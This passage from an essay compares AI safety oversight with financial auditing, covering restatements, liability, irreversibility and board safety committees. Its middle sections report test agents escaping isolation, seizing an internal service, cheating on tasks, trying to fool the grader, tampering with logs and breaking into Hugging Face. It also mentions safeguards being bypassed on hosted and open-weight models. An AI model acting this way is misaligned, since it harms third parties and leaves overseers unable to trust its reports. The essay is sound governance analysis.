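Checks of AI models would also be harder to repeat. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and expect a similar reading, but two competent teams might get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A second team could still repeat the simpler parts, such as comparing a sample of alerts with the company's record of its investigations. Much of the benefit probably comes from auditors knowing that their work might be checked, so the second team wouldn't have to repeat everything.

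### Private auditors or public ones?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to audit AI developers under their proposed equivalent of the PCAOB. They don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Their proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

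In *Public vs private bodies: who should run advanced AI evaluations and audits?*, Stein and colleagues (2024) argue for a larger public role. They studied nine auditing systems, including those for nuclear safety and medicines. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They cite the size of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying companies' claims. Private firms under public oversight would mostly handle audits of governance and computer security, and tests that need only a model's answers. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for the work.

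The sensitivity of the information is a strong reason for governments to evaluate weapons risks themselves. To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an evaluator may need classified knowledge of which steps are hard, and a government can share this more easily with its own cleared staff than with a start-up. Public evaluators also don't depend on fees from the developer. But they can't match AI companies' salaries, and without legal powers they still rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. A government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race may also not welcome a report that slows one of them down.

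Recent events at the PCAOB show that politicians can weaken an overseer without repealing the law behind it. This is a reason not to put every test in one government office, but it also weakens the case for private auditors, who would need an overseer that politicians could weaken just as easily. The division of work that Stein and colleagues suggest seems the better starting point for a safety committee. Private firms could sign opinions on access rights and incident handling, where ordinary audit methods already work, and public specialists could test for dangerous capabilities. Each could comment publicly if the other's results looked wrong.

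### When the test itself causes harm

An accounting firm can give a bad opinion or leak a client's secrets, but its checks, such as counting the machines in a warehouse, don't usually cause damage. Testing an AI model's dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, because the tester asks the model to use them, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Several times in 2026, misconfigured tests of hacking ability let models enter the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. ITPro ran a headline attributing incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular. OpenAI had listed Irregular, under its former name, Pattern Labs, among the five testers it named the year before.

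Public evaluators have also had trouble. OpenAI reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute told it about a routine evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the scope of the test. This happened inside simulated networks.

The rules that followed Enron wouldn't have prevented any of this. An evaluator could refuse all payment, own no shares and rotate its staff every five years, and still connect a test to the open internet by mistake. PCAOB inspectors also review an audit after the auditor has signed it. They can still find a weak audit then, but an inspection that came after a dangerous AI test would be too late to contain it. An inspector of AI auditors would need to examine the test environment beforehand and have the power to stop a test in progress.

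Safer tests may be less informative. A model in a sealed network that barely resembles the real world is more likely to recognise the test, so the evaluator learns less about what it would do elsewhere. A more realistic test does more damage if the model escapes. Financial auditors don't face this trade-off, because checking accounts more thoroughly costs more money but doesn't endanger other companies.

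The law on who pays for the damage is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Without protection, one accident could bankrupt a small non-profit, and careful groups might refuse to run the most important tests. But if the protection is too broad, the company whose systems a model entered might have nobody to claim from. Compulsory insurance could help, if insurers were willing to offer it, because it would give victims a source of compensation and insurers a reason to inspect the tests. Until then, a safety committee would need to ask who can stop the test and how quickly, which no audit committee has to ask its accountants.

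## What happens when a mistake is found too late?

Audits miss errors every year, and investors tolerate this partly because companies can correct their accounts later. The machine-tool maker discovered the side letter five months late and still published the correct profit figure. AI developers can repair many mistakes too, often much faster. But a few of their decisions are irreversible, and the resulting harm could be more than any company could pay for.

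### How companies correct their accounts

Companies have three ways to correct an error, according to Ideagen's *2023 restatements report*. If the error is material, the company reissues its old accounts, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. If it is immaterial, the company can revise the old figures when it next publishes them beside the new ones (a "little r"), or correct the error in the current year's accounts. Companies often use a little r for small errors that have piled up. Suppose a company overstated its profit by $1 million in each of five years. Each overstatement may have been too small to mislead anyone, but subtracting the whole $5 million from this year's profit would distort it, so the company revises the earlier years instead.

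Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest total in 20 years. Errors in classifying debt and equity appeared in 27 per cent of them. Errors in revenue recognition, the machine-tool maker's problem, came second at 14 per cent. Fewer companies now report to the SEC, as Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* points out, so the long decline in restatements may overstate how much accounts have improved.

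Most of these corrections are probably revisions, the milder kind. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said in 2022 that revisions had risen from about 35 per cent of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 per cent in 2020. If full reissues still made up roughly 24 per cent of restatements in 2025, as they did in 2020, they would account for about 94 of that year's 391. This is only a rough guide, because the share has changed so much over the years. Munter also warned companies not to let their wish to avoid a full reissue influence their judgement of what is material.

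Serious corrections are more common after a change of auditor. The PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that, between 2005 and 2024, an average of 29 per cent of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditors in the preceding year, compared with 11 per cent of companies in general. New auditors may notice errors that their predecessors had stopped questioning, or troubled companies may change auditors more often. If the first explanation is even partly right, AI developers might also benefit from occasionally bringing in a new evaluator.

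### Who gets the money back?

The exchanges' requirement to recover executives' bonuses comes from SEC Rule 10D-1 and covers the three financial years before the company had to restate. The rule applies to both Big R and little r restatements, whether the cause was misconduct or a mistake, according to the National Law Review. Suppose the machine-tool maker's chief executive earns a bonus of 1 per cent of pre-tax profit. She received $1 million on the reported profit of $100 million, but the correct profit was $88 million, so she must return $120,000 even though she knew nothing about the side letter. The company is not allowed to insure her against the loss.

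The rule gives executives a reason to care whether the accounts are accurate, but the $120,000 goes to the company. An investor who bought shares at the inflated price and sold them after the restatement gets none of it. To recover the loss, that investor would have to sue, usually alongside others in a class action, and would generally have to prove that the company or its executives knew the accounts were wrong or acted recklessly. Investors filed 207 securities class actions of all kinds in 2025 and 226 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Overall Size of Securities Class Action Filings Reached New Heights in 2025* (2026). When a company settles, much of the money comes from its insurers or the company itself, so current shareholders partly fund the compensation paid to former ones.

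Sarbanes-Oxley also lets the SEC put the penalties it collects into a fund for the investors who lost money. WorldCom paid $750 million in cash and shares into such a fund, a small fraction of what its shareholders had lost.

Correcting a financial report can do little for people who relied on the original. In November 2001, Enron restated its accounts back to 1997, removing around $600 million of profit, and within a month it was bankrupt. Shareholders claimed losses of around $40 billion and later recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks that had done business with Enron. Many employees held their retirement savings in Enron shares, partly because the company paid its contributions in shares that they couldn't sell until they were 50. About 20,000 employees lost some $2 billion in total. A settlement in 2004 brought them $85 million, about 4% of their losses. Later payments added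 to this, but the employees did not recover most of their savings.

Financial reporting is much better at correcting the record than at repairing the harm. Enough money could still have repaired most of the financial damage at Enron, if anyone had been able and willing to pay it, but money can't repair every harm from AI.

### What a developer can take back

Customers reach a hosted model over the internet, and it runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, days after releasing it. Most failures of hosted models can be fixed this way, and developers fix them faster than companies restate their accounts.

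Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was much more drastic. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everybody. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

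Anthropic trained a new safety classifier and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision.

It isn't clear that Fable 5 needed to be offline for so long. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including much weaker ones. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders with access to those models could check the claim. Anthropic also complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a new way around a model's safeguards. It is working with other companies on a score based on how much the technique helps an attacker,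 how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A committee could use this score to decide how quickly to withdraw a model, much as an audit committee uses materiality to decide how to correct an error.

Kimi K2.7 was one of the other models that reproduced the demonstration. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models for anyone to download. If the US government had decided that Kimi was the danger, no company could have switched off all the copies. Moonshot could have taken down its own files, but it couldn't have deleted the copies people had already downloaded or added better safeguards to them. Safeguards built into published weights are also fairly easy to remove. In 2023, researchers removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

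Publishing weights has benefits, and some of them exist because the decision is irreversible. Researchers can study the model, small companies can adapt it, and neither can suddenly lose access to it, as businesses that relied on Fable 5 did in June.

Theft of a model's weights is as permanent as publishing them, because a thief who returns the file can keep a copy, and it has none of the benefits. Brundage and colleagues list information security, including the theft of models, among the four categories of risk that auditors should examine. Theft may do less harm than publication at first, since fewer people have the weights, but the developer may not know about it and so can't warn anyone.

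Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 sued the company, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Florida's suit refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the men to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax. These are allegations, and OpenAI's responsibility is in dispute. But even if the families won everything they asked for, the money would not reverse their loss.

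| Mistake | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model has a weak safeguard | Patch or withdraw the model | Any help that attackers have already received |
| A model breaks into another company's systems | Stop the model and help the victim to secure its systems | The copying of confidential data |
| Published weights turn out to be dangerous | Warn people, help them to defend themselves, keep back the next version | The copies already downloaded |
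| Someone steals the weights | Improve security and alert the authorities | The thief's possession of a copy |
| People die | Change the model and compensate the families | The deaths |

A hosted model can also cause the harm in the last row, so being able to withdraw it helps only if the developer notices the danger in time.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, nearly four months after the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit relies on two old, general areas of state law: public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community, and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed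 environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

The state mainly wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order would require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, and the state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he calls risky. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the state seeks monetary damages, but the title of the complaint mentions civil penalties instead. Damages compensate a victim, while a civil penalty punishes the company and usually goes to the state.

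The size of the penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

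OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The point is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, but it is less convincing as a defence because a company can be negligent in the same way as its competitors.

The case also depends on knowing what went wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. A listed company that finds its old accounts unreliable must tell investors within four business days, but California had to use subpoenas and still says it doesn't know the extent of the problem.

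A court order could make the next incident less likely, and that may well justify the suit. But the complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which no court could remedy afterwards.

### When waiting is worth more than acting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible choice calls for more caution than a reversible one in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by building a dam in a valley. Developers who wait can still build later, but if they build and then learn that the valley was more valuable than they thought, they can't restore it. Anyone who builds now therefore loses the chance to use better information. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss matters even for people who don't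 mind risk and care only about the average outcome.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring society $2 billion of benefits in each of the next two six-month periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that criminals will eventually learn to exploit, causing $30 billion of harm in the second period. If the developer waits six months, tests will show for certain whether the flaw exists. The developer could also offer the model only as a hosted service and withdraw it after six months if the flaw turns up. A flawed model would have caused $2 billion of harm by then.

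| Choice | Result with no flaw (90%) | Result with a flaw (10%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | +$4 billion | −$26 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Wait, then publish only if the tests find no flaw | +$2 billion | 0 | +$1.8 billion |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if the tests find a flaw | +$4 billion | 0 | +$3.6 billion |

Waiting is $0.8 billion better than publishing now, because the developer gives up half a year of benefits but avoids the $26 billion loss. Publishing now would still pass a simple cost-benefit test, because it is better than never publishing. Hosting the model immediately is the best option in this example, since the developer gets the early benefits and can still change its mind.

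If the tests detected the flaw only half the time, the developer would publish after waiting in 95 per cent of cases, including the 5 per cent in which the tests missed the flaw. The average benefit would be $1.9 billion and the average harm $1.5 billion, leaving $0.4 billion, which is less than the $1.0 billion from publishing now. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better only if the tests detect more than about 71 per cent of flaws.

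So the value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. Evaluations often can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a committee that delayed publication for six months to repeat the same weak tests would lose the benefits and learn little. But when tests are poor, never publishing can be better than publishing now. If the flaw were 15 per cent likely, publishing now would lose $0.5 billion on average, and waiting and then publishing would lose $0.4 billion if the tests caught only half the flaws. Never publishing would then be the best of the three choices, unless better tests became available.

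Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would speed up the development of a drug, some patients may die because the developer waited. The $2 billion of benefits in the example should include those patients' lives, however hard they are to value, and a large enough benefit would again favour publishing now. Delay also prevents little harm if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model. That can be a sensible argument for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, they will all publish without waiting.

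### When the company can't pay

The example so far is about what would be best for society. The developer might choose differently, and liability is supposed to correct this by making a company pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to take sensible precautions, even if nobody tells it which ones.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) examines when this works. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about harm beyond that point. Suppose the developer in the example has $5 billion in assets and receives all the benefits of publication. A 10 per cent chance of losing everything costs it $0.5 billion on average, whereas the average cost to society is $3 billion. To the company, publishing now is worth $3.5 billion and waiting is worth $1.8 billion, so it publishes. It would prefer to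 wait only if it had more than $22 billion to lose.

Shavell also thought liability fails when companies can escape being sued, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to its source. That could easily happen with AI. If a criminal uses an anonymous copy of a published model to break into a hospital, the victims may never find out which model it was. But liability also has two advantages. Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks of their own products, and courts have to act only when something goes wrong. Shavell concluded that the law should often combine liability with regulation.

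For ordinary AI failures, liability may work reasonably well. A large developer can pay for a faulty medical answer or the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, and the prospect of paying should make it more careful. The theory supports rules and checks before deployment more strongly where the possible harm is very large or hard to trace. Those rules could still be poor, since regulators would have to estimate the same uncertain risks.

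### How much larger the worst case is

Financial reporting also has victims whom nobody can fully repay, such as Enron's employees, but most direct losses from false accounts are limited because a shareholder can't lose more than the value of the shares. At its peak, Enron's stock was worth only about $70 billion in total. The effects can spread when many companies fail together, and in 2008 governments had to rescue banks whose losses threatened the whole economy, but no single company's false accounts could kill millions of people.

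No similar limit applies to an AI system that helps someone cause a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of the lives lost. That is more than 200 times what Enron was worth at its peak, and more than any company could pay. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would have had no dealings with the developer. Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, and it may never happen. But even a small chance of it can make the average harm from a failure much greater than an average based only on the failures developers have repaired so far.

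Compulsory insurance could pay for part of the harm. US nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant, an arrangement that would provide roughly $16 billion. AI developers have no equivalent scheme, and some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require developers that sell to the government to have explicit cover for AI-related risks. An insurer that might have to pay would have good reason to check a developer's safeguards beforehand. But a pool the size of the nuclear one would cover only a thousandth of a $16 trillion loss, so for the largest risks a safety committee would have to act before the developer took the irreversible step.

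## Can a committee built to oversee reports decide whether a model is used?

The machine-tool maker's audit committee could take a $40 million sale out of the accounts, but it had no say in whether the machines left the factory. A safety committee that has to act before an irreversible step would sometimes have to stop or delay the company's most valuable product, so it needs the power to do that.

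### Delaying a report and delaying a product

An audit committee has something close to a veto over the annual report, since a company can hardly publish accounts that its directors won't support. Using this veto does the company fairly little harm. If it can't finish the report on time, it can notify the SEC and take another 15 days. Its share price may fall, and a very long delay could get it delisted, but it could go on selling its products in the meantime.

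Holding back an AI model can cost much more. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a week, so a six-week delay by the safety committee costs $600 million. If one in ten of the models the committee delays is dangerous, ten such delays will cost $6 billion and prevent harm once. The delays are worth it if that harm would have exceeded $6 billion. But because everyone in the company can count the lost sales and nobody sees the harm that was prevented, the directors would have to keep using their power after several delays that looked like a waste of money.

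They would also need different information. When the machine-tool maker's committee investigated the side letter, the sale was months old and the proof was in an email. A safety committee has to judge how a model will behave and how people will use it, often from unfinished tests that management ran. If it waits for better evidence, as an audit committee can when it doubts a figure, it delays the product.

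### Accounts that stand still and models that don't

A large listed company has 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its quarterly report and 60 days after the end of the year to file its annual one. Audit committees typically meet about eight times a year, which suits this calendar well because the results they review are from a period that has ended. For example, December's revenue doesn't change while the auditor checks it in February.

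A developer can alter a model while evaluators are still testing it, and the time between releases is shrinking. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of review to how fast things change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and rely on automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. An audit committee's meeting schedule suits only the periodic reviews, so someone needs the authority to act between meetings on everything else.

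### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it to training runs in May 2026. The models were working as agents, meaning they could use software tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI meant them to work separately and, in many cases, without internet access.

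- In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, closed the gaps they knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
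- On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents were looking for help with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

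According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program and tried to tamper with logs, which an auditor would want to rely on afterwards.

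OpenAI chose the period that the investigators examined. Fortune (2026) and Greenblatt both give it as 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research's page for the same report (2026) starts it on 26 June. On either account, the period began after the warning in late May, the event a board would most need to understand. A committee with an audit committee's power to instruct outside investigators could have set an earlier start date.

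### How much warning was there?

A team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, so even a committee that met monthly could have heard about it in time. The alert on 27 June left two weeks before the break-in, enough to call a special meeting. When the agents got back on the internet on 8 July, only three days remained. By then the company needed staff or software that could stop the tests immediately.

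OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the committee probably didn't know either. More frequent meetings wouldn't have helped unless somebody had told the directors what the internal team had seen.

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff receive an urgent page for the most serious alerts, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early signs and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitoring in response, and agents that behave differently may be harder to catch.

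### The moments a committee would have to cover

A committee that could only block releases would have had no release to block in July. Its authority would need to start with training, because the agents first reached the internet during training runs. That authority would also need to cover the company's own use of a model and all testing, whether by the company or outsiders, because a misconfigured test can let a model into other companies' systems. Release is still the most important stage for controlling misuse, because far more people can then try to get dangerous help from the model.

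| Moment | Decisions the committee could make | Decisions that can't wait for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which safeguards a large run needs before it starts; whether it may restart after a serious incident | Stopping the run when monitoring detects a breach |
| Internal use and testing | Which models may use tools or the internet, and under what monitoring | Stopping a test or withdrawing a model from staff |
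| Outside testing | Who may test a model with its safeguards off, and who is responsible for containing it | Cutting off the tester's access |
| Release | Whether to release, to whom and with which limits | Withdrawing a model that is causing harm |

The directors could set the rules for the right-hand column in advance and check afterwards that staff had followed them. The committee itself is better suited to deciding whether to restart. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the rules had required approval from someone outside the research and security teams, that person could have asked how the agents had been communicating and whether they could do it again. The company says its new rules will be clearer about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

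### What OpenAI's committee is allowed to do

OpenAI already has a committee with more authority over products than an audit committee has. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. According to The Decoder, the other members when OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Altman had left by then.

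OpenAI's statements differ slightly on the committee's power. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee itself could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays".

The strongest wording is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to its restructuring. Under it, Kolter's committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. An audit committee has no similar power to make a company follow stricter accounting rules than GAAP. Delaware agreed to similar terms and called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security,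 according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or internal tests. The memorandum mentions halting only for releases. It also says the committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them. These powers could reasonably cover a decision to resume a dangerous test. But the details are in a contract between the foundation and the company that OpenAI hasn't published, so a director who wanted to stop the July tests might first have had to argue about what the contract meant.

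These powers have some legal backing because California can take disputes about the memorandum to court. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, although that provision does not require his consent. The Accord gives its signatories' committees no comparable protection.

### Whether the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted a release. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring. He said the committee's questions or requests for data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

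This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. Its requests for data may be its most useful power, because management has to answer them before the committee finishes its review. But in the testimony the campaign quotes, Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two delays that met no resistance don't show what would happen if a delay threatened a launch that management badly wanted.

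The committee's access to information is a weaker point. Not For Private Gain, which has pressed OpenAI to disclose more, found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, though it may have missed staff whose roles aren't public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. The restructuring terms gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, with about a month left, Kolter was still the only such director.

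So the directors probably rely mainly on the company's staff. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders, assesses models and makes recommendations to management. Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's leadership appointed the group, so the information the board needed to challenge the chief executive came from people he had chosen. Caputo suggests that the board should ratify the appointments, that members should have protection against dismissal, and that their funding shouldn't depend on the company's growth.

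WorldCom shows why a direct route to the board matters. The finance chief asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone her inquiry. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and the fraud came out within weeks. An OpenAI employee who was worried in May about the agents' message board would have needed a similar route to Kolter.

### The 2026 reorganisation

The safety reorganisation reported at OpenAI in 2026 concerned its staff, not the board committee. In July, Johannes Heidecke announced that he was leaving as head of safety systems, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Chen argued that this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. That may well be true, but the people who check the models now report to an executive who is also responsible for research.

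The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Not For Private Gain, which reviewed each of the restructuring terms in September, found that the Safety and Security Committee was still part of the foundation's board and that Kolter still chaired the committee. But staff changes could weaken the committee if its members now get less information or get it later.

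### Who decided to pause?

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its most important work several times after July. On 7 August it said it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

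In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

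The public record doesn't show who made these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman defended the August pause on X by saying OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities got ahead of safety. Jain spoke for the company in September. Neither statement establishes whether management acted alone, the committee insisted, or the two agreed. Kolter testified in May, before the decisions were made. The committee's only clearly documented role that summer was to oversee the company's review of the break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

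The pauses do show that OpenAI was willing to make substantial sacrifices. The company says the security work caused significant expense and delays to its research. But if management chose every pause, the pauses are weak evidence that the committee could impose one. It would be much better evidence if the committee had said no when management wanted to go ahead. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing the date and outcome of each committee decision, without the technical details that a competitor or an attacker might use.

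In the month OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The two companies had different models, so both may have been right. Both were preparing to go public, which gave their managers another reason to care about delays.

### Committees that stop drug trials

For decades, medicine has had part-time committees that stop valuable products. These data monitoring committees are small groups of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results of a clinical trial while it is running. In many trials, neither the company nor the doctors treating the patients know who is getting the drug, so only the committee and its statisticians can compare the groups.

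The committee usually works with stopping rules that the organisers wrote before the trial began. Suppose half the patients in a trial receive a new drug and half a placebo. The committee will stop the trial for harm if the drug group has at least 35 of the first 50 deaths, 64 of the first 100 or 92 of the first 150. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to be in either group, so the chance of reaching the limit is about 1 in 300 at each check. The chance of stopping the trial by mistake is therefore at most about 1 in 100 over all three checks.

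At the first check, 31 of the 50 deaths are in the drug group. A company's directors might decide whether to stop based on how nervous or hopeful they were, but under the rule the trial continues. At the second check, the drug group has 66 of 100 deaths, and under the rule the trial stops. Without a rule, someone could explain away the 66 deaths by arguing that the patients in that group were probably older. Fixing the number in advance makes that argument harder to make, though a committee can still depart from the rule if it has a good reason.

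In December 2006 one of these committees ended the development of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which Pfizer had spent around $800 million. The committee found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in a control group of about the same size. A harmless drug would produce a difference at least that bad in only about one in 200 trials. The committee recommended stopping the trial on a Saturday, and Pfizer stopped it that day. Its shares fell about 11 per cent on the Monday. Formally this was only a recommendation, but Pfizer could hardly have kept giving patients the drug after hearing it.

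The torcetrapib trial shows that outsiders who meet occasionally can stop a company's most promising product within hours, but not that they could do the same for an AI model. Deaths are easy to count, and the trial had a control group to compare them against. An AI safety committee seldom has a control group, and the next serious failure may be of a kind that nobody thought to measure.

Some AI failures are still clear enough for a rule. A developer could decide that if an agent reaches the internet from a test that is supposed to be isolated, all tests of that model stop until someone outside the team approves a restart. A similar rule for training runs would have required OpenAI to stop in late May, before anyone understood what the message board meant. The rule would also interrupt some harmless work, and the committee would need to track how often, because staff who had to stop every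 day for trivial reasons would soon look for ways around the rule.

### Boeing had a safety committee

Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the work, so no inspector knew to check it.

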